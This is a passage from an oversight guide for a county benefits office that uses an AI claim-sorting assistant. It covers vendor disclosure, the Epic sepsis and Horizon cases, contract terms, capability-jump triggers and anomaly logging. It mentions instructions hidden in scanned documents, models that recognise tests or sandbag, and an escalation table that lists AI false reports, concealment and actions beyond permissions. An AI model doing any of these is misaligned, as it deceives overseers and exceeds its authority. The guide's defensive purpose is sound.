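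A fixed count is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it measures only how much the system has been used. If the AI makes a certain serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that it affects none of the first 100 patients and an 8% chance that it affects none of the first 500. For a mistake that affects one patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing no case among 500 patients is 78%. Those odds may be tolerable for the pilot, which covers only topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). They would be much less tolerable for drugs that can kill. An overseer who copies the schedule should also make each step depend on results, and restart the count when the vendor changes the model.

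Review by doctors is a check within the service, so it does not replace an outside assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows for one by letting Nolla share de-identified patient data with third-party auditors the state has vetted. It also says it is not an endorsement, which a hospital manager should remember if a salesperson mentions Utah's approval.

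Some doctors thought the state was moving too fast. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed it. The state went ahead with Nolla six months later.

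### Weighing who the user is

Utah's schedule is based on the number of patients and doesn't account for how vulnerable each one is. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose giving priority to vulnerability. They argue that developers test general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult, and so miss harms to children, teenagers and old people.

They identify five characteristics that affect how much harm a given fault does:

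- how well the user understands what the AI is and where its limits lie
- how easily the user can stop using it
- whether the user is still learning the skill that the AI takes over
- how much the user has the authority to decide, such as spending money or refusing care
- how likely the AI is to replace the user's contact with other people

Under their proposal, one incident can be enough to escalate a case to the operator and regulators if it involves, say, a user who understands the AI poorly but controls a lot of money, while many incidents among less exposed users might not be. The reasoning about authority is persuasive, because an invented fact does more damage when given to an official who can stop someone's benefits than to a student writing an essay.

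Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works. Williams and Scurrell describe the five characteristics as hypotheses that still need testing, including whether they are independent and can be measured reliably. The scheme doesn't assign them weights, so two overseers could disagree about the same incident. The number of incidents also matters, because many small ones can reveal a common cause. Williams and Scurrell seem to accept this, since they separately recommend that regulators add up low-severity signals to catch harm that builds slowly.

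The scheme is also an awkward fit for the county, because the assistant's users are clerks with a great deal of authority, while the people it can hurt are claimants who never use it. The manager would have to assess both groups. She could still adopt a simple version now, in which a single serious error affecting a claimant who is homeless or severely ill leads to an immediate review, whatever the monthly count.

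### When the use changes

An assessment covers a system in a particular use, so a change of use should trigger a new one, even if the software is identical. In Canada, departments must update the impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. The EU Act will require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer that uses an AI tool for a high-risk purpose when it was sold for low-risk work can legally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Utah's agreement with Nolla is stricter, since the company may offer only the services described in its proposal unless all parties agree to a change in writing.

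An office can start using an AI system for a new purpose without buying or installing anything, so the change is easy to miss. Suppose the county buys a chatbot to help staff draft letters. A clerk starts pasting in claims and asking whether the applicant qualifies, the answers seem good, and colleagues do the same. Within a few months the office has an eligibility system that nobody approved. An overseer can catch this only by knowing which tools staff have and how they use them. Even large organisations struggle to keep track of their tools. City & State (2026) reported in August 2026 that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools.

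The manager can write down the approved use of each tool in a few sentences and ask staff every quarter whether it is still accurate. She should reclassify the tool, and consider a new assessment, if any of these things happen:

- A tool that staff used for drafting or summarising starts to influence decisions.
- The tool gains a permission, such as sending letters or changing payment records.
- A new group starts using it, for example temporary staff or claimants themselves.
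- It begins to handle a new kind of case, such as disability claims.
- The office reduces the time or the number of people available for checking.

### Classifying the county's assistant

The rules above don't bind a US county office that sorts benefit claims, but its manager can use them to see how risky other governments would consider her system.

| Rule | How it would classify the assistant | Would an outsider have to assess it? |
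|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Probably Level II or III | Yes, at least one expert before launch, possibly from elsewhere in government |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk | No, the provider assesses it |
| US federal memorandum | Probably high-impact | No, a colleague inside the agency can review it |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Not covered, since it does not deal with hiring | No |

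The Canadian level depends on how easily a claimant can recover from a wrong refusal. If appeals take a week, the effects are short and reversible, which suggests Level II. If they take four months and people fall behind on rent in the meantime, Level III is more realistic. Both levels require a peer review, so she can act before settling on one. The level also affects how she staffs the office, because the April 2023 text of the directive requires a human to make the final decision at Level III, and four and a half minutes per claim is not enough for that.

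By her own answers, a wrong refusal can do lasting harm, the assistant affects thousands of people who often have little money, and the clerk cannot check most of its recommendations. Only its permissions are modest, since it cannot stop a payment by itself. She therefore has good reason to request an outside assessment now, even if the monthly re-check finds only the usual four errors, provided the likely benefit justifies the cost. If the vendor offers an update that lets the assistant issue refusals directly, she should have the assessment done before enabling it.

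## Test how much the vendor will disclose

An assessment costs money and can take months, so the county manager should write to the vendor first. The vendor may already have the results she needs. If it won't share them, its reasons will help her decide whether to call in outside assessors.

### Six requests that need no expertise

The manager can make all six requests below without knowing any machine learning. She only has to check whether each answer contains something definite, such as a count, a date, a name or a document.

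| Request | Good answer | Evasive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on cases like ours | "Of 1,500 benefit claims from three counties, it got 30 seriously wrong", with the rule for what counted as wrong | "98% accurate" | "We don't share performance data" |
| Known failures | A dated list, for example "misreads irregular wages", with advice on what to do | "No system is perfect" | "Our defect list is internal" |
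| Model version and notice of changes | The model's name and date, and a promise of 30 days' notice | "You always get the latest technology" | "We may change the service at any time" |
| Incident history | The number of serious incidents at all customers in two years, with causes and fixes but no customers' names | "No major incidents", with no definition of "major" | "We can't discuss other customers" |
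| Who tested it independently | The full report, with the tester's name, the version tested and who paid | "Independently validated" | "The report is confidential" |
| Permission to test it ourselves | Written permission and a test copy of the system | A demonstration with the vendor's own examples | "Our terms of use forbid testing" |

In the first row, the good and evasive answers describe the same error rate. With the good answer, the manager knows what kind of claims were tested, so she can compare the 30 errors in 1,500 claims with the four in 200 that her own staff find. The "98%" in the evasive answer could come from much easier claims. Counts are also easier to judge than the R-squared value that puzzled the city privacy specialist.

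If a vendor lists no known failures for a system that many offices have used for a year, it either isn't looking for failures or isn't disclosing them. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know when that model changes, but it can ask the developer and pass on the answer.

### When silence is evidence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Suppose ten vendors sell claim-sorting assistants, with serious error rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the range of rates but not which vendor has which rate.

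If every vendor stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5%. The five vendors with rates of 5% or less publish because it makes them look better. Buyers now know that the silent vendors have rates from 6% to 10%, with an average of 8%, so the vendors at 6% and 7% publish too. That raises the average for the remaining three to 9%, and the vendor at 8% publishes. The vendor at 9% then publishes because buyers would otherwise assume its rate was 9.5%. Only the vendor at 10% has no reason to publish, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence. Economists call this process "unravelling".

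The argument works only if disclosure is cheap and credible, vendors have the results, and buyers notice which vendors are silent. In practice, these conditions may not hold.

A vendor may have good reason to withhold some details. Explaining exactly how its assistant spots false claims would help people who want to submit them, and detailed results could help a competitor. The manager should ask whether the missing material would change her judgment of the risk, a question similar to Anthropic's "significantly redacted" test. She can also offer to keep the answer confidential, which removes most of the commercial objection.

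The vendor may never have measured its system's error rate. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop when buyers cannot tell whether a seller has anything to disclose, because a seller with bad results can pass for one with none. A vendor that hasn't measured its error rate looks less dishonest than one that hides it, but claimants are no better protected, so someone should measure how often a housing benefit system wrongly refuses claims.

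Finally, vendors have little reason to publish results if buyers don't ask for them or don't treat silence as a bad sign. In laboratory experiments that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, people playing the buyer judged silent sellers too generously, and sellers took advantage by withholding poor results.

### How common silence is

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of an annual survey, scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 the year before, but 55 of the 100 items were new in 2025, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

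Companies were more willing to publish what their models can do than what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published test results for capabilities, but only two gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risk. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on those questions can get a misleadingly high score. Every company published a log of changes, but at least six published no policy for naming and retiring versions.

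When most vendors withhold the same information, a refusal is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors have a seriously faulty system, and 18 of those 20 refuse to share test results. If 60 of the other 80 also refuse, then 18 of the 78 that refuse, or 23%, have a seriously faulty system. The figure was 20% before the manager asked, so a refusal should barely change her estimate.

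The index measures what developers make public, which may be less than a vendor will tell a paying customer. It doesn't measure safety, since a company earns the point even if the result it discloses is bad. One company's excuse for not taking part was that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers give developers more reason to disclose.

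### Which refusals should trigger an assessment

A second request can make a refusal more informative if it removes the vendor's innocent reasons for refusing. In the example above, suppose the manager writes again, offers confidentiality and drops anything that would help fraudsters. If 15 of the 20 faulty vendors still refuse but only 10 of the 80 sound ones do, 60% of those still refusing have a serious fault. These figures are invented, but there is some evidence that asking again leads companies to disclose more. After the index team sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or updated their answers on 19 items on average, and the average score rose by almost ten points. However, those companies were under pressure from a public ranking, which the manager cannot apply.

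She should make a second request when the vendor:

- withholds test results or an outside report as commercially confidential
- refuses to discuss incidents because they involve other customers, in which case she can ask for numbers and causes without names
- cites security, in which case she can ask for the error rate without the details of how the system detects fraud

If the vendor refuses again and the system can do serious harm, she should treat the refusal as a trigger for an assessment. Some answers justify one without a second letter:

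- The vendor forbids the county to test the system on its own claims. The county already sees what the assistant does with those claims, so a test would reveal few secrets.
- The vendor will not say whether it changed the model after the county's error count rose. It needs no new research to answer.
- The vendor admits that nobody has tested the system on benefit claims.

### True figures that mislead: the Epic sepsis model

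A vendor can also answer every question and still leave the buyer with the wrong impression. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who gets sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes University of Michigan researchers who noted that nobody had published an independent validation of the model.

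The researchers tested the model at their own hospital, which was already using it. They compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

Epic objected when the study came out in 2021. Its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do first, and that the hospital's alert threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but even more missed cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.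 That is about 38 alerts for each additional patient caught, which some hospitals might accept.

Epic's figures were not false, but its model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A later study supports this explanation. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it found that the model was right 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, 62% using only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

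The benefits office could have the same problem. If its vendor counts a refusal as wrong only when the claimant wins an appeal, it will count every wrongly refused family that never appeals as a correct decision. The manager should always ask how the vendor defined an error.

Other hospitals had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65, with single hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, so a buyer should ask for results on cases like its own. But vendors' figures sometimes hold up. Patel and colleagues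 found an AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's separate index of patient deterioration, almost the same as Epic's figure of 0.80.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. In three of the four systems, the result was at least as good as Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold varied from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's could get poor results. By August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. A hospital manager who asked only about "the Epic sepsis model" could easily receive good results for a version the hospital does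 not have.

### Investigators called in late: Horizon

The Michigan researchers had their own data and could publish what they found. The investigators of Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, had neither advantage. Their case shows what can happen when an organisation controls the evidence against its own software, although Horizon was not an AI system.

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in branches nationwide in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, generally had to pay for any shortfall that Horizon showed. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters had no access to such evidence. Many who reported problems were told that nobody else had them. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting,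 most of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

In a 2010 internal report defending Horizon, a senior Post Office manager warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that it would have to halt its prosecutions if it seemed to doubt its own system. This was a good reason to commission a review, but the Post Office waited until 2012, when it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, under pressure from members of Parliament.

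Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 found no evidence so far of system-wide problems but disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. The same month, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to mention faults he knew about. Convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020.

Second Sight then examined individual cases for a mediation scheme. In February 2015, one of its directors told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office had not given the firm the full prosecution files it needed. In March, the Post Office ended Second Sight's contract, shortly before the firm's final report was due.

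The evidence came out only through a lawsuit, in which 555 claimants asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a record of Horizon's faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office questioned whether the log existed, then whether it was relevant, and then argued that Fujitsu controlled it. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version was not remotely robust. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

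The claimants' request for the log was similar to the second request in the table above, and making it required no knowledge of the software. The worst obstruction came from the Post Office, Fujitsu's customer. A county that has relied on its assistant to refuse thousands of claims would also have something to lose from an assessment, so it should limit its own power to interfere as well as the vendor's.

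### Secure the right to an assessment in the contract

The county has the most bargaining power before it signs, because the vendor wants the sale. Its lawyer should draft the terms, but the manager can ask for these:

- The county may commission an assessment at any time and choose the assessors. The vendor may object only to a conflict of interest or a specific security risk.
- The vendor will supply a test copy, logs and version history, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The parties can settle the exact level of access when the county requests an assessment.
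- The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, or notice within two working days for an urgent security fix. It will keep the previous version for six months so that assessors can compare the two.
- The vendor will report a serious fault within five working days of learning of it, even if it first appeared at another customer.
- The county may test the system itself and share the findings with regulators, other customers and the people affected, after giving the vendor a short time to fix anything dangerous.
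- The vendor will obtain matching rights from the developer, or state in writing which ones it could not get.
- If the vendor obstructs an assessment, the county may withhold payment, suspend the system and leave without a penalty.

The developer may refuse to grant any rights to a small vendor's customer. The manager will then at least know, before she buys, which parts of the system nobody can examine for her.

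The county's contract with the assessors should also let them send their report directly to the elected board, and nobody whose decisions they are examining should be able to dismiss them or withhold files from them.

If the county has signed a contract without these terms, it can ask for them at renewal or whenever the vendor wants something from it, such as acceptance of an update that lets the assistant issue refusals directly.

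## Watch for jumps in capability

Suppose the county gets its outside assessment, and the assessors conclude that the benefits assistant is safe as long as a clerk confirms each decision. Some AI models follow instructions they find in documents, but this assistant cannot read scanned letters, so the assessors do not test whether it would follow instructions that a claimant hid in one. Six months later, the vendor switches to a model that reads scans well. The monthly re-check finds two errors instead of the usual four. But the assistant may now follow instructions hidden in scans, a weakness that nobody has tested for and that the error count does not measure.

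A capability jump is a larger increase in what a system can do than its past trend or last assessment allowed for. It can invalidate an assessment even if nothing has gone wrong, because assessors often rely on what a system cannot do. Overseers tend to look for bad news, so they can easily miss a jump, which usually looks like an improvement.

### What an overseer can see

The county manager can watch for five signs of a jump:

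- **A new model version.** She should ask the vendor what it can do that the old one could not.
- **New tools, memory or permissions.** What an advanced AI system can do depends partly on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. An unchanged model that gains web search can look up claimants online.
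- **Tasks that used to fail and now succeed.** Staff can keep 20 tasks that the assistant gets wrong and try them again after every update.
- **A warning from the vendor or developer.** In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Warnings can come late, though. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that the model had been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks by then.
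- **Public measurements of the underlying model.** These can be late too. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It made that judgment on 23 September and published it on 9 November.

The failed tasks are the most useful of the five because they test the county's system on the county's own work. General scores are a poor substitute. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capability index.

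### METR's time horizon

The best-known public measurement is METR's time horizon, which measures how difficult a task an AI model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has the AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

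For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the AI's own working time is usually several times shorter.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's latest figures, for November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

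These figures are weak evidence of how well an AI would handle benefit claims. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train models on them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with AI companies' own data on how AI performs in their daily work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 50% success rate is also far below what a benefits office needs, and METR says measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks.

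The trend still gives the manager a rough idea of how fast the models behind her vendor's product are changing. She should not draw conclusions from a missing figure, because METR skips some releases.

### How many months ahead of trend

A horizon of 20 hours means little to a board member. It is easier to understand how far ahead of schedule the model is:

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(observed ÷ predicted)

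The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 10 hours for a new model. If METR measures 20 hours, the model is one doubling, or 3.6 months, ahead of the trend. At 15 hours it is 0.58 doublings, or 2.1 months, ahead, and at 40 hours it is two doublings, or 7.2 months, ahead. A model measured at 10 hours is on trend, even if its users find it impressive.

The result depends heavily on which trend one chooses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. With the earlier doubling time of seven months, the prediction for Opus 4.6 would have been 6.4 hours, which puts the model about six months ahead. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the prediction is 8.1 hours and the lead is two months.

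The measurement was also very uncertain, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the model anywhere from two months behind the seven-month trend to almost two years ahead of it.

An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor matters less, because it changes the observed and predicted figures alike and so does not affect the number of months ahead. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

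The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The irregularity is between about 2 and 30 minutes, so it should not distort comparisons among today's models much.

### Claude Mythos Preview

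Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "leap" in finding software flaws and in exploiting them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill separately.

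For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index, which had risen in a straight line since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its distance above that line divided by the line's monthly rise. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

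The evidence on finding flaws is less clear than it first looked. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but people were also searching much harder because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. The county would have the same problem if its staff re-checked 400 claims instead of 200 and found twice as many errors.

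One test came close to distinguishing between the two explanations. Several AI scanners had reportedly already checked curl, a widely used program, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model probably improved more on raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

Other evaluators agreed that the model was better but disagreed on how surprising the improvement was. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model was on trend for its size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking skills had still crossed a worrying threshold. These views are compatible with Epoch's, because a model can become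 dangerous even when capabilities improve at the expected rate.

The case matters to the county even if its vendor never uses Mythos. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies in Glasswing, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Suppose an earlier security review of the county's benefits website left some minor flaws unfixed because attackers could do little with them. Once attackers have a model like this, that reasoning no longer holds, even though the website hasn't changed. No vendor would notify the manager, who would have to learn of the new risk from public measurements or the news.

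### From computing power to perplexity

The first company policies measured jumps by computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. A developer that doubles its computing power and halves the amount needed for a given result has reached that fourfold increase. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 set the multiple at two, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for six.

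The companies later dropped these multiples. Anthropic now publishes risk reports on a schedule. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind uses the alert thresholds described earlier, which depend on test results.

The computing power used to train a model has become a weak guide to what it can do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. They included models that were the most capable available at release.

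In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare models by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of the next word fragment as someone choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers usually give the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss", and a lower loss is better. OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

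Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, is available before the later stages of training, so it could give an early warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

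Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures, which use an Anthropic index of general capability:

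| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first two models have the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

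Kaplan also objects that a developer can change the number by altering how it trains or tests a model, and that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Comparing loss across companies is also difficult because each measures it on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more fragments per word, which lowers its perplexity per fragment.

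The objection that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning applies less to a trigger for assessment, because a developer that only has to admit assessors has less reason to redirect its research. A sudden fall in loss would be a good reason to examine a model more closely, though a steady loss would not justify less scrutiny. Kaplan prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's own threshold also concerns the last of these.

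Capability can't be measured directly. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of it has equal units like a thermometer's, so nobody can say exactly how big a jump is. Expressing a jump as months ahead of trend makes its size easier to understand but does not solve this problem, because a month of progress in 2026 may be a larger gain in capability than a month in 2023.

### How a jump can go unseen

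Some jumps go unnoticed because the test is too easy. If the old model scores 97% on a benchmark and the new one 99%, you can't tell from the scores whether the new one is slightly or vastly better. Epoch found that several benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were "saturated", meaning that scores were already close to the maximum. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Both problems made the two models look closer in capability than they were.

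Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. The county's list of failed tasks can also become too easy, so staff should add harder ones once the assistant passes 15 of the 20.

A jump can also build up from many small changes. Suppose the assistant completes 30% of the office's hardest practice claims, and the manager has decided to investigate any update that raises this by at least ten percentage points. The vendor releases an update every month, and each adds four points. After a year, the assistant completes 78%, and no update has prompted an investigation. She can catch the gradual rise by comparing each version with the one the assessors examined instead of the previous one. New tools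 need the same comparison, since web search, memory and permission to send letters may each seem harmless alone.

Jumps in capability are hardest to detect when a model behaves differently under testing. A model may pick up clues that it is being tested and act more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call "sandbagging". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concludes that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and today's main methods of checking their behaviour to work less well.

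An overseer cannot settle this herself, but she can ask assessors how they checked for it. Her monthly re-check uses real claims that the assistant has already processed as ordinary work, so it can show how the assistant normally behaves, though not what else it could do.

### What to do when every release is more capable

Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so almost every new model will be more capable than the last. If each one required an outside assessment, a vendor that changed models every two months would trigger six a year. If each assessment took one to three months, as Canada's guide suggests for a peer review, assessment could be continuous.

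Looking only for departures from the trend would remove many of these. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, yet METR considered the advance "roughly on-trend". (It could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the tasks were not hard enough.)

However, an assessment can go out of date even when progress is on trend. At the current pace, the time horizon becomes about ten times as long in a year, so a finding in January that a model could not do something may well be wrong by December.

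The trigger should therefore depend on what the last assessment assumed. The manager can ask the assessors to list everything they relied on the system being unable to do, in words that her staff can check. For the benefits assistant, the list might be:

- It cannot read scanned documents.
- It cannot look up claimants outside the case file.
- It cannot carry information from one claim to another.
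- It cannot change a payment or send a letter by itself.

After each update, staff go through the list and retest the assistant on the tasks it failed before. If every assumption still holds, the county does not need a new assessment for that update. If the assistant can now read scans, the manager switches that feature off, or has a clerk read the scans, until assessors have tested the new ability. They may need to examine only that ability, which costs less than a full new assessment.

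A report that the underlying model is several months ahead of trend should prompt the same check and a letter to the vendor, but it is not enough on its own to justify an assessment. Staff cannot test a few of the assumptions, such as whether the model can recognise a test or whether attackers can combine minor flaws. For those, the manager should ask the assessors how long their conclusion is likely to hold and put the expiry date in her calendar.

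## Notice and record strange or harmful outputs

Between assessments, the county manager will learn most of what she knows about the assistant from clerks who notice something odd. An anomalous output is an answer or action that the system's stated purpose and past behaviour do not explain. In many organisations, nobody looks for such outputs. Williams and Scurrell cite 2025 figures showing that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used.

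### Decide which outputs need action after one occurrence

The assistant gets about 40 claims seriously wrong in a normal month, so one more wrong refusal is weak evidence that anything has changed. A clerk should correct it and add it to the count. But the assistant has no permission to stop payments, so if it stops even one, a control has failed.

| Output | Example | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|
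| Serious harm or a near miss | A severely ill claimant almost loses her benefit because of a wrong refusal | After one case |
| Action outside the system's permissions | The assistant changes a claimant's bank details | After one case |
| False report of its own work | Its notes say it checked the payslips, but the log shows it never opened them | After one case |
| Concealment | It deletes the record of a failed step | After one case |
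| Ordinary error | It misreads a date | When the rate rises |
| Drift | Refusals creep up from 20% to 26% over six months | When the trend persists |
| Worse results for one group | It wrongly refuses people with irregular wages more often than others | When the groups' rates differ |
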